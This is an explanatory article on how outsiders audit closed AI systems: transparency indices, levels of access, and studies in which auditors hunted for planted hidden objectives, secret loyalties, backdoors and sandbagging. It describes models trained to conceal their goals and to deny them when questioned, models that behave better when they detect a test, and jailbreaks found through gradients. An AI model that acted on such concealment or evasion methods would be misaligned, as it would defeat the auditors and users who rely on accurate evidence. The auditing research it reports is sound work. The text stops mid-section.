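# Inspecting closed AI systems from outside: hidden weights, encrypted data and undisclosed reasoning

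## What a closed AI system hides, and from whom

A closed AI system is one that outsiders can use but cannot examine. Its core is a model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The developer keeps the weights secret and runs the model on servers it owns or rents. Customers use the model through a chat product or an API, which lets outside software send requests and receive answers. Other models have open weights, which anyone can download and run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces a September 2026 ranking in which the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

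Developers used to publish more. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and a table of its data sources. The 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described capabilities, limitations and safety work but, as *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes, left out the architecture, number of weights, hardware, amount of computation, dataset construction and training method.

Whether a fact is hidden depends on who is asking. A developer can keep its training data from customers, describe it to a regulator in confidence, and bar most of its own employees from opening the files. An external evaluator, a person or organization outside the developer that tests the model or reviews the developer's evidence, usually has more access than a customer but less than the developer's staff.

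### One request, from training data to answer

Suppose a hospital purchasing officer asks a commercial chatbot which of two cloud companies should store patient records, and the chatbot's developer owns a stake in one of them. Most of what shaped the chatbot's answer happened months before the officer asked.

First the developer gathered text. The usual sources are public datasets, web crawling, licensed archives, users' conversations, writing by paid workers, and synthetic text from other models. Employees then filtered and mixed this material. The hospital cannot see which articles about the two cloud companies were included, or whether a filter removed the unflattering ones.

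Training came next. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neural network predicts each token from the ones before it. The network's weights start out random, and after each prediction the software adjusts them slightly to make the right token more likely. Fine-tuning is shorter, further training on material that the developer picks for a purpose, such as sample conversations, human ratings of answers, or tasks with checkable results. It turns a predictor of web text into an assistant that answers politely and refuses some requests. A developer could also conveniently use fine-tuning to make the model prefer one cloud company over another.

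The service puts a system prompt before the officer's question. This is a set of instructions from the developer or from the company that built the product. Routing software may then choose which model answers, for instance by sending easy questions to a cheaper model or switching to another when a safety filter is triggered. In the ranking that Mozilla reproduces, the scores for Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol are for deployed systems with such fallbacks, so a published score can describe more than one model. The provider may also serve a quantized copy of a model, with the weights rounded to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run.

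Inside the chosen model, the tokens pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines incoming numbers with its own weights and passes on new numbers, called activations. The weights are the same for every customer. The activations exist only while the model processes this one question, and anyone searching the computation for a trace of the developer's investment would have to examine them.

The last layer produces logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

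p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If only three tokens were possible, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, are called log probabilities, and some APIs return them for a few of the most probable tokens. The software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The officer sees only the tokens drawn, so a recommendation of company B looks the same whether B had a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

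Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Providers often replace it with a summary or leave it out, mainly to keep rivals from training on it.

The table gives the usual position at each step. Contracts and national laws shift individual cells.

| Step | User | External evaluator | Regulator | Developer's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A public summary at most | Usually the same | Documentation, where the law requires it | Data teams see most of it; suppliers may hold the rest |
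| Weights and activations | Nothing | Rarely, by special agreement | Rarely | A restricted group, who see numbers without labels |
| System prompt and routing | Sometimes a published prompt | What the developer chooses to tell | What it asks for and has power to obtain | Product teams |
| Chain of thought | Often a summary | Sometimes the full text | What it asks for and has power to obtain | Monitoring and research teams |
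| Logits | A few log probabilities, on some APIs | The same, or more by agreement | Rarely | Engineers |
| Answers | Their own | Answers to their own tests | Complaints and incident reports | Traffic on the developer's own service, within privacy rules |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. According to *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the accompanying Code of Practice adds duties to document the model's identity, training data and computing resources. Much of that documentation goes to authorities, not to the hospital.

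A developer's staff see the most of a closed AI system, but even they lack some information. A developer that trains on a rented cluster needs the cloud company to tell it how much energy the training used. A developer whose customers run the model themselves may know little about what they use it for, as IBM and the enterprise AI company Writer both say.

### Secrecy and complexity

The last column of the table grants access to a system's numbers but not to their meaning, which remains hidden from everyone. *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, the lack of technical training that keeps most people from reading code, and the mismatch between how machine-learning systems compute at scale and how people reason. One of Burrell's examples is a small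 neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Every weight is open to view, but the network's inner units do not correspond to the steps a person would name, such as finding a loop or a vertical stroke.

All three apply to the hospital. The developer will not say whether its fine-tuning data favoured one cloud company. The purchasing officer could not read the training code even if the developer provided it. An engineer with the code, the data and every weight could still be unable to identify which numbers produced the recommendation.

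Each of these problems needs a different remedy. A law can end secrecy and an expert can stand in for the officer, but publishing a model does not make its complexity easier to understand. Only research on what goes on inside models does that, and so far only in part. Secrecy and complexity also make each other harder to overcome. When a developer answers "we don't know why it does that", an outsider cannot tell whether the developer really doesn't know or is withholding what its staff have found. Keeping the weights secret also reduces the number of people who could work on the complexity.

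### How much developers disclose

The most systematic measure of what companies choose not to disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products.) For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computation; 30 cover the model itself, including its evaluation and release; and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two people scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised the average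 score by nearly ten points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

| Company | Weights of its 2025 flagship model | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Closed | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Closed | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Closed | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 49 | 35 |
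| DeepSeek | Open | not scored | 32 |
| Meta | Open | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Open | not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | Closed | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Closed | not scored | 14 |
| xAI | Closed | not scored | 14 |

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, where they earned an average of 15% of the available points, followed by usage (25%) and computation (26%). Twelve of the 13 companies published test results on capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers cannot tell how far the scores reflect memorized answers.

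The fall from 58 to 40 is partly due to companies disclosing less, but the indicators also changed. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 as they were, wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from older ones. Several became stricter. For example, a company now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for, whereas before it could earn a point by describing a model as capable of "text generation". A few became easier, since companies need to name only their five largest data sources of each type, and can often earn a point by saying which supplier holds a missing figure.

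The companies scored also changed, which accounts for about 11 points of the 17-point drop. Losing five companies that had averaged about 63 in 2024 lowered the average by 2.6 points, and adding four that scored badly lowered it by about 8.5. The other 6 points come from the nine companies scored in both years, whose average fell from about 55 to 49. That fall includes the effect of the stricter indicators on those nine, and the indicators probably lowered the newcomers' scores too. Nobody has rescored the 2024 disclosures under the 2025 rules, so how much of the drop the stricter indicators explain is unknown. They cannot be the only factor, because IBM's and Writer's scores rose steeply under the same rules.

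The average score peaked in 2024 partly because the method changed. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to submit reports for the first time, and the new information in those reports added 14.2 points to the average. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, by which time it had also switched its flagship from an open model to a closed one.

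Companies that stopped disclosing a particular fact are better evidence of a real retreat, because these cases don't depend on how an indicator is worded. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training corpus in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) and withheld it in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta had reported training on 16,000 chips of a stated type. For its next flagship, Llama 4, it gave the type and the total hours but not the number of chips, and it published no technical report. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) recounts that Google published the documentation for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments.

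The December 2025 edition still appears to be the latest. The index records whether a company has disclosed something but does not check whether the disclosure is true, which limits its use to anyone inspecting a system.

### Why open weights are not transparency

Stanford HAI distinguishes openness from transparency, though people often confuse them. A model is open if the public can get its weights, and a company is transparent if it tells the public a good deal about its practices. In the 2025 transparency scores, the five companies with open flagship models averaged 50, and the eight with closed ones averaged 35. But IBM accounts for most of that gap. Without it, the open group averages 39, and Writer, whose weights are closed, outscores every open developer except IBM.

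A larger audit supports the same point. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 releases with public weights on the 24 indicators that concern pretraining, the long first stage of training. The 27 releases that offered little beyond the weights averaged 5.19 out of 24. Of those, 23 stated the size of the training data, five explained how the developer had acquired it, and none gave the training code or enough detail to rebuild the dataset. The other 14 also came with substantial code and data, and averaged 16.07. Part of the gap comes from the method, because access to code and data both defined the groups and earned points. Still, the low scores show how little information about pretraining comes with the weights. Using a different method, Mozilla similarly found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the description of training data that the standard definition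 of open-source AI requires.

Documentation also does not consistently improve from one release to the next. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that the documentation score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed level in 7. The report on Meta's first Llama named its data sources, gave the proportion of each, and met all three criteria on how Meta processed the text. The documentation for Llama 2 gave no breakdown of sources and met none of the three criteria. The documentation for Llama 3.1 met all three but still did not name the sources.

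With open weights, the hospital's technical adviser could run the model privately, read its activations, fine-tune it, and keep a copy that nobody can alter afterwards. The adviser would still not know what the developer trained the model on or what the developer found in its own tests.

### What an outsider cannot rule out

The hospital's adviser can ask a closed model thousands of questions about cloud companies and read the answers. Even if all the answers look fair, several unwelcome explanations for them remain possible.

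The model might have a hidden objective, a goal that training produced and that ordinary answers do not reveal. This can happen by accident, when training rewards something slightly different from what the developer wanted. If n independent tests find no misbehaviour, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ten thousand tests without a failure are therefore still consistent with a rate of almost 3 in 10,000, or nearly 300 failures a day for a service that handles a million daily requests. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model that behaved differently only after a particular phrase would pass every test that lacked the phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^25 possible five-token phrases, which is too many to test.

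A more specific worry is secret loyalty, where a model covertly serves a principal (a party whose interests an agent serves) that its users do not know about, such as a government, an executive, a single engineer with access to the fine-tuning data, or the developer itself. Loyalty to the developer is the hardest to rule out. Evidence from the company can help show that no rogue employee tampered with the model, but it counts for much less when the company is the suspect, because the company writes the documentation, chooses what to publish, and controls which copy of the model the evaluator tests. In the hospital's case, even a slight bias towards the developer's own investment, in answers where both choices are defensible, would be worth money to the developer and very hard to distinguish from an honest opinion.

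With poisoned data, however, the developer may be the victim. An attacker plants text on websites that crawlers visit, or in a dataset that a supplier sells, so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The developer may not know about it, and outsiders who cannot search the training data cannot help find the planted text.

Finally, the model may change after the test. All 13 companies in the 2025 index published a change log, but six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) disclosed no adequate protocol for versions, which would tell customers how the company numbers, replaces and retires its models. Developers also choose what to include in their change logs. A new system prompt, a different routing rule or a more heavily rounded copy of the weights can alter the answers while the product keeps its name, so the adviser's ten thousand tests describe only the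 system as it was during testing.

Silence about training data is not evidence that any of these possibilities is real. They matter because even a diligent customer cannot bring their probability close to zero by asking questions alone.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have some good reasons for keeping things back, the best of which is to prevent theft and misuse. Someone who steals the weights has the whole product, and can fine-tune it to stop refusing to help with, say, a cyberattack. Publishing the weights gives everyone that ability, and no developer can recall a file that thousands have downloaded. This is a serious argument for closed weights, but it hardly applies to the rest of the table, because nobody can run the model from a list of data sources or a dated record of changes. Only one of the index's 100 indicators measures whether the weights are open. Eight of the 13 companies,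 including Anthropic and Google, even describe how they protect their weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues judge that these descriptions reduce security little or not at all.

Google goes further and applies the security argument to facts about training. It says that computation figures, combined with a model's size, architecture and data, could help attackers and rivals reconstruct its approach, and that details about the data would invite poisoning. The first argument has some force when exact figures are disclosed together, but less for any single figure. On the second, secrecy also makes poisoning harder to detect, because attackers can already post material on the public web for crawlers to collect, and outsiders who might find it in the training data can't look.

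The reason companies give most bluntly is competition. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic says that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects "competitive advantages and intellectual property". IBM and Writer publish their computation and costs and are still in business; IBM put the total for one Granite model at $10 million. They are limited evidence that the leading developers could do the same, since both sell to companies that want such assurances and neither is racing to build the strongest model. The figures probably do have commercial value for the leading developers, which justifies keeping them from rivals but does not explain keeping them from a regulator or an evaluator who is bound to confidentiality.

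Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is a newer concern. A rival that collects enough answers can copy much of an expensive model's skill for a fraction of the cost, and chains of thought and log probabilities are more useful for this than answers alone. The developer therefore has good reason to limit what an API returns to anonymous customers. That reason does not apply to documents, since nobody can distil a model from them, and an evaluator under contract needs far fewer outputs than a copyist does. Secrecy also hides distillation itself, as only seven of the 13 companies disclosed which other models their flagship derives from.

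Fear of lawsuits is one motive for secrecy that companies rarely mention. Describing the training data can give evidence to people suing over it, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such copyright case. A published risk assessment can likewise help a customer who is later harmed and sues. Sometimes the law itself prevents disclosure. In 2024 the German developer Aleph Alpha explained that it could not give anyone access to its training data because German copyright law required it to delete them after use.

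Most of these arguments justify keeping information from thieves, rivals or litigants, but they don't rule out showing it to a few people in confidence. However, each additional person with access makes it more likely that the weights or the data will leak.

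## Choosing the access that a question needs

Every grant of access costs money and risks a leak, so an inspector should ask for the least access that will settle the question. To work out how much that is, the inspector writes down the claim and asks what observation would disprove it. "The chatbot does not favour our own cloud company" is a claim about answers, so anyone who can collect enough of them could refute it. "We never trained the chatbot to favour our own cloud company" is about what the developer's staff did. Answers alone could not refute that claim, because a model can pick up a preference from ordinary web text, but a file of slanted fine-tuning examples could.

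An inspector should ask for the weakest access that would probably expose a false claim, not just the weakest that could. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests, at random. An inspector who sends 10,000 requests has a chance of 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or 63%, of seeing at least one such answer, and 30,000 requests raise the chance to 95%. If the dangerous answer comes only after a secret phrase, the chance is close to zero for any practical number of requests, even though the inspector could type the phrase.

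### The steps between black box and white box

The usual terms for types of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI. With black-box access, an inspector can only choose inputs and see the outputs. White-box access gives an inspector the whole model, including its weights, activations and gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight or input would change the output. It also lets the inspector fine-tune the model. Grey-box access is anything in between. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the model was built and used: code, documentation, training data, details of deployment, and the developer's own test results. An inspector can have extensive outside-the-box access without any access to the model, or the reverse.

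Access to log probabilities offers slightly more than black-box access, and its main use is to save queries. An inspector who relies on sampling needs about 10,000 answers to estimate, to within a percentage point, how likely a chatbot is to answer "B" to a particular question. With log probabilities, one query is enough. But if the model reasons before it answers, the probability applies only to that chain of thought, so the inspector has to average over many chains.

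The raw chain of thought helps distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or holds back, but only to the extent that the written reasoning matches the process that produced the answer.

Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the model. Safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid that training. An inspector who wants to know what a model could do if misused therefore learns more from a fine-tuned copy than from the original. The developer can offer this access through an API, where the inspector submits the examples and the developer fine-tunes a copy on its own servers without sharing the weights.

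An inspector with access to activations, the numbers a model computes internally, can train a probe on them. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the model's state, such as whether it is answering deceptively. An inspector who can also change the activations can, for example, push the model towards honesty and see how its answers change.

None of this requires the developer to hand over a copy of the weights. With what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box access", the inspector can run any such procedure on the developer's machines but cannot take the model away. A custom API, a supervised room at the developer's office or a secure enclave could provide it.

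### The argument over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are too weak for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every input, so testers try the ones that occur to them, and a developer who knows the tests can fix those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Queries also don't show which part of a system produced an answer. If a chatbot refuses to write malicious code, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter in front of it, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much either, because its explanations may not match how it reached the answer.

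White-box methods replace some of this guesswork with calculation. An attacker can use gradients to find the changes to a prompt that are most likely to make the model misbehave, including strings of apparent gibberish that no human tester would think of. Researchers computed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using the gradients of open models, then found that the attacks also worked on the closed ones. Inspectors can also change the activations directly, which may provoke a failure whose trigger they could not guess.

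Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. A black-box tester can only collect answers and look for flattery, but a white-box tester can check whether any classifier can identify the user as conservative or liberal from the model's activations. If none can, the model has no basis for that kind of flattery. The example is a little optimistic, because a capable model probably does represent the user's politics, and finding this doesn't show how the model uses them. A classifier may also fail merely because it is a poor one.

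In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) ask what access every audit needs. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the finished model. Only the finished model gives direct evidence of how the system behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce many different models. They recommend black-box access to it as the minimum, because this exposes few secrets, works on any design, lets the auditor try situations that have not yet arisen, and takes few enough resources to repeat.

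To decide what else an auditor needs, Cen and Alur treat the audit as a hypothesis test. They write the requirement as a function g of the model f, so that the model complies if g(f) ≤ 0. The hospital's adviser from the previous section could invent pairs of offers from the two cloud companies and put each pair to the chatbot twice, with the names swapped. A neutral chatbot would recommend the developer's company in half the answers. If p is the actual share and the hospital tolerates a deviation of two percentage points, the requirement is:

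g(f) = |p − 0.5| − 0.02 ≤ 0

The margin of error on p is about 3 points with 1,000 independent answers, which is too wide, but falls to about 1 point with 10,000, so a measured share of 54% would then refute the claim of neutrality. Black-box access is enough, and the weights would add little.

If the requirement is instead that "the chatbot never gives a dangerous answer", the function becomes a maximum over all inputs rather than an average, and a sample of ordinary inputs reveals very little about a maximum. This difference explains most of the apparent disagreement between the two papers. Cen and Alur's main example is a New York City law on bias in hiring software, which concerns selection rates, while Casper and colleagues worry mostly about jailbreaks, backdoors and dormant abilities, which concern the worst case.

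Both papers agree that audits should include queries and that some questions need more access than that. They also agree that an auditor who wants to know what developers intended, or whether they took reasonable care, has to look beyond the model. Cen and Alur recall that Facebook's ranking software once gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a "like", which spread misinformation and went unnoticed inside the company for about two years. An auditor who read the training objective might have questioned that weighting at the start. The remaining disagreement is about how much access auditors should get by default. Cen and Alur think that access to the whole pipeline is often unnecessary and hard to standardize, while Casper and colleagues think that developers can control the risk of leaks well enough to grant much more access than they do.

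Black-box results match how a system would behave in practice only if the provider gives auditors the same model as everyone else, and if the model does not detect the test and behave better as a result. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that this match is guaranteed.

Cen and Alur's framework also helps decide which side should be disadvantaged when evidence is missing. If the auditor presumes that the model complies, the company gains by handing over as little as possible, because the auditor then lacks the evidence to overturn that presumption. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the company has to supply enough evidence to clear itself. The New York law requires "statistically significant" audits without specifying which presumption applies. In Cen and Alur's reading, this omission rewards employers for releasing little data.

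### A hidden objective and four teams

Both papers argue from what each technique can do in principle. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested experimentally whether people with different access would find a planted fault.

Researchers gave a language model a goal that its users would not want: to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on synthetic documents that described 52 invented flaws. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Next they trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. It then also exploited the other five, which had appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general goal rather than just 47 separate habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the goal when questioned.

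Four teams who knew none of this had three days to work out what was wrong with the model and why. The three teams that could examine the weights and search the training data all found the objective. The fourth team had only API access and didn't find it.

The successful teams combined several techniques. They provoked strange replies in conversation and searched the training data for text that would explain them. They also used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into many features that a person can often label by topic. A feature that responds to text about flaws in reward models is a strong hint about where to look next.

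This is the best-known evidence that deeper access helps, but we can't tell from it which part of the access mattered. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, and it was only one team. The data were also unusually revealing, since they included documents that came close to describing the objective. If a goal arose by accident, the data would probably contain no such documents.

### Which tools find more

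Human teams are expensive and can play such a game only once, so later researchers have replaced them with AI agents. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. In one simple case of secret loyalty, the model quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, and they trained the models not to confess, using two methods. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

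| Tools given to the agent | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that makes the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplies the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus activations changed to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

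The three best tools don't require access to the model's internals. They work because training a model not to confess its hidden behaviour mostly affects what it writes as the assistant. When it writes the user's side of the conversation, a technique that Marks and colleagues introduced, it may reproduce what it learned from its training data. One model praised everything that researchers from Anthropic showed it and treated everyone else normally. When it wrote users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. When the model had been trained with the easier concealment method to overcome, the investigating agent used this clue to identify the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour.

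White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group of models, those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by three or four points. In the hardest group, models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

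These results don't overturn those of Marks and colleagues. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent no training data to search and no way to fine-tune the models, and most of its white-box tools gave readings from a fixed set of 50 prompts. The agent also failed to use good evidence when it had it. After being shown features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, it kept asking generic questions. A stronger agent might do better with the same tools. The winning methods also need more access than the term "black-box" suggests. They involve making the model write the user's messages or starting its replies for it, and a customer can't do either if the provider fixes the chat format.

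Queries work much better on a small model. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) examines statistical models that predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated, and they had GPT-6 Astra look for it using only the model's predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. They also had it describe two unflawed neural networks, and giving it the weights hardly helped. Its descriptions accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions with the weights and 94.7% without.

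There were also many other complaints. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the check they had fixed in advance. Most of those were real but trivial, and 15% of the total did not appear in the model. The prompt had also named the three kinds of flaw to look for. Still, the contrast with language models makes sense, because someone can see most of what a model with 25 inputs does by varying them systematically, while a language model's prompt can be any text.

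False alarms matter even more when investigators are judging a whole model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could spot sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during tests. Using prompting and probes, the investigators classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. When they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

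The value of deeper access depends on the claim being checked. Training on a single correct worked example of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so it didn't reliably detect concealment. That hardly matters to an inspector who only wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous, because the trained copy shows what it can do.

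### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Inspectors and developers negotiate over packages of access more often than over single items, and two proposals from January 2026 try to standardize these packages. One of them, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), defines three access levels by what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator, and how much time the evaluator has.

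Access Level 1 (AL1) gives fairly extensive black-box access. The evaluator can query several versions of the model, including one without safety training, read the raw chain of thought, and turn off the safety filters. The developer supplies the system prompt and basic facts about training and safeguards. AL2 adds log probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over token sampling, and details of the developer's test methods. AL3 adds access to activations and gradients, the ability to define what fine-tuning should reward, full internal test reports, and a detailed breakdown of the training data. The evaluator gets at least 20 working days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3.

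Charnock and colleagues intend these levels to clarify what counts as the "appropriate" access that the EU's Code of Practice requires. In practice, access had not fully met even the lowest level. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which left little time to rerun failed tests or design new ones. Charnock and colleagues also reported that no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

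Papers define access levels differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but moves the raw chain of thought and the system prompt from AL1 to AL2. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify it as grey-box. To interpret a claim that an evaluator had "black-box" or "AL1" access, readers need a list of what the evaluator could see and do.

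An access level describes what an evaluator received, while an assurance level describes how far a reader can rely on the conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which apply to a company's practices as well as its models.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Main access, added to the level before | What could still escape |
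|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | API access to several versions, chains of thought, logits, some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; practice that departs from the documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to internals, samples of logs and training data, decision records, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; faults in whatever was not sampled |
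| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data, records of computing use, authority to examine anything | Tampered monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Evasion methods and cryptographic weaknesses that nobody yet knows |

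The cost figures are rough guesses, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. They thought AAL-1 was already achievable, expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026, and thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027 if investment began soon.

The most important boundary is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the lower two levels, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Such an audit can reveal carelessness and, at AAL-2, that a company published only its favourable test results, but it cannot rule out that the developer secretly trained the model to be loyal to the developer.

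### Five claims and what would refute them

The table applies this to five claims a developer might make to the hospital. Its second column lists the weakest access that would give an inspector a fair chance of catching a false claim.

| Claim | Access needed | Evidence that would refute it | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The chatbot doesn't favour our own cloud company." | Black-box; log probabilities reduce the number of queries | A clear preference across thousands of paired questions with the names swapped | Bias that appears only in unusual conversations |
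| "The model can't help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack." | Black-box with safety filters off, plus fine-tuning | A fine-tuned copy, or one with better tools, that succeeds | Abilities that a more skilled tester would bring out |
| "The model has no hidden objective." | Control of the chat format, activations, fine-tuning and searchable training data | Several kinds of evidence that point to the same goal | Objectives that leave no trace the tools can find |
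| "We never trained the model to favour our company." | Outside-the-box: fine-tuning data, instructions to human raters, training code and logs | Examples or instructions that reward the preference | Whether these are the files the developer really used |
| "We followed our own safety procedure before release." | Outside-the-box: decision records, internal test results, staff interviews | A missing approval, or a failed test that nobody acted on | Records that staff altered or withheld |

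The hospital can check the first claim itself, paying only for the queries. Checking the last two requires no access to the model, and probing its activations would not help.

The claim about hidden objectives is the hardest to check, and even full access to the weights would not settle it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no feasible inspection of the weights will find. To rule out a deliberate backdoor, an inspector therefore also needs evidence of how the developer made the model, from the training data to the final weights.

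## Checking which model is answering and how it is built

So far the hospital's adviser has assumed that the model answering is the one named in the contract. But the seller often isn't the developer. A cloud company may run an open model on its own servers, and a relay resells access to closed models by forwarding each request. A relay can charge for an expensive model, answer with a cheap one and keep the difference, and the customer sees plausible text either way. A seller may also have rounded the weights, added a system prompt or updated its software without meaning to deceive anyone.

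Asking a model what it is isn't enough to identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models about themselves. The models usually named the right family and developer, but they were right about their size or rounding less than 5% of the time. When a system prompt told other companies' models that they were Meta's Llama, they usually said they were. The adviser would do better to compare the model's answers with a trusted copy's.

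### Comparing two sets of answers

The standard way to test whether an API serves the same model as a trusted reference comes from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). The inspector chooses a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues asked for continuations of 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, each 100 characters long, in five languages. The inspector sends each prompt about ten times to both the reference and the API, with the same settings, and keeps the first 50 tokens of every reply. This gives 250 replies from each.

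Inspectors can check which model is answering by comparing its answers with a reference. For an open model, they can run the published weights themselves, but for a closed model they have to use the developer's own API or answers saved from it earlier. They can therefore check whether a relay serves the same model as the developer's API, or whether the API's answers have changed over time, but not whether the API ever served the model the developer described.

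Next the inspector measures how similar the replies are. The similarity k of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the reference's replies and the API's:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2·E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two separate replies from the reference, q and q′ are two from the API, and E is the average over all pairs. If the reference and the API run the same model, replies from different sources are as similar as replies from the same source, and the MMD is close to zero.

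Suppose one prompt asks for the name of a colour, and the reference and the API each return ten answers. The reference returns "red" nine times and "blue" once, while the API returns "red" three times and "blue" seven times. Of the 45 pairs of reference answers, 36 match, a fraction of 0.80. Of the 45 API pairs, 24 match, or 0.53. Of the 100 mixed pairs, 34 match, or 0.34. The MMD is 0.80 + 0.53 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.65.

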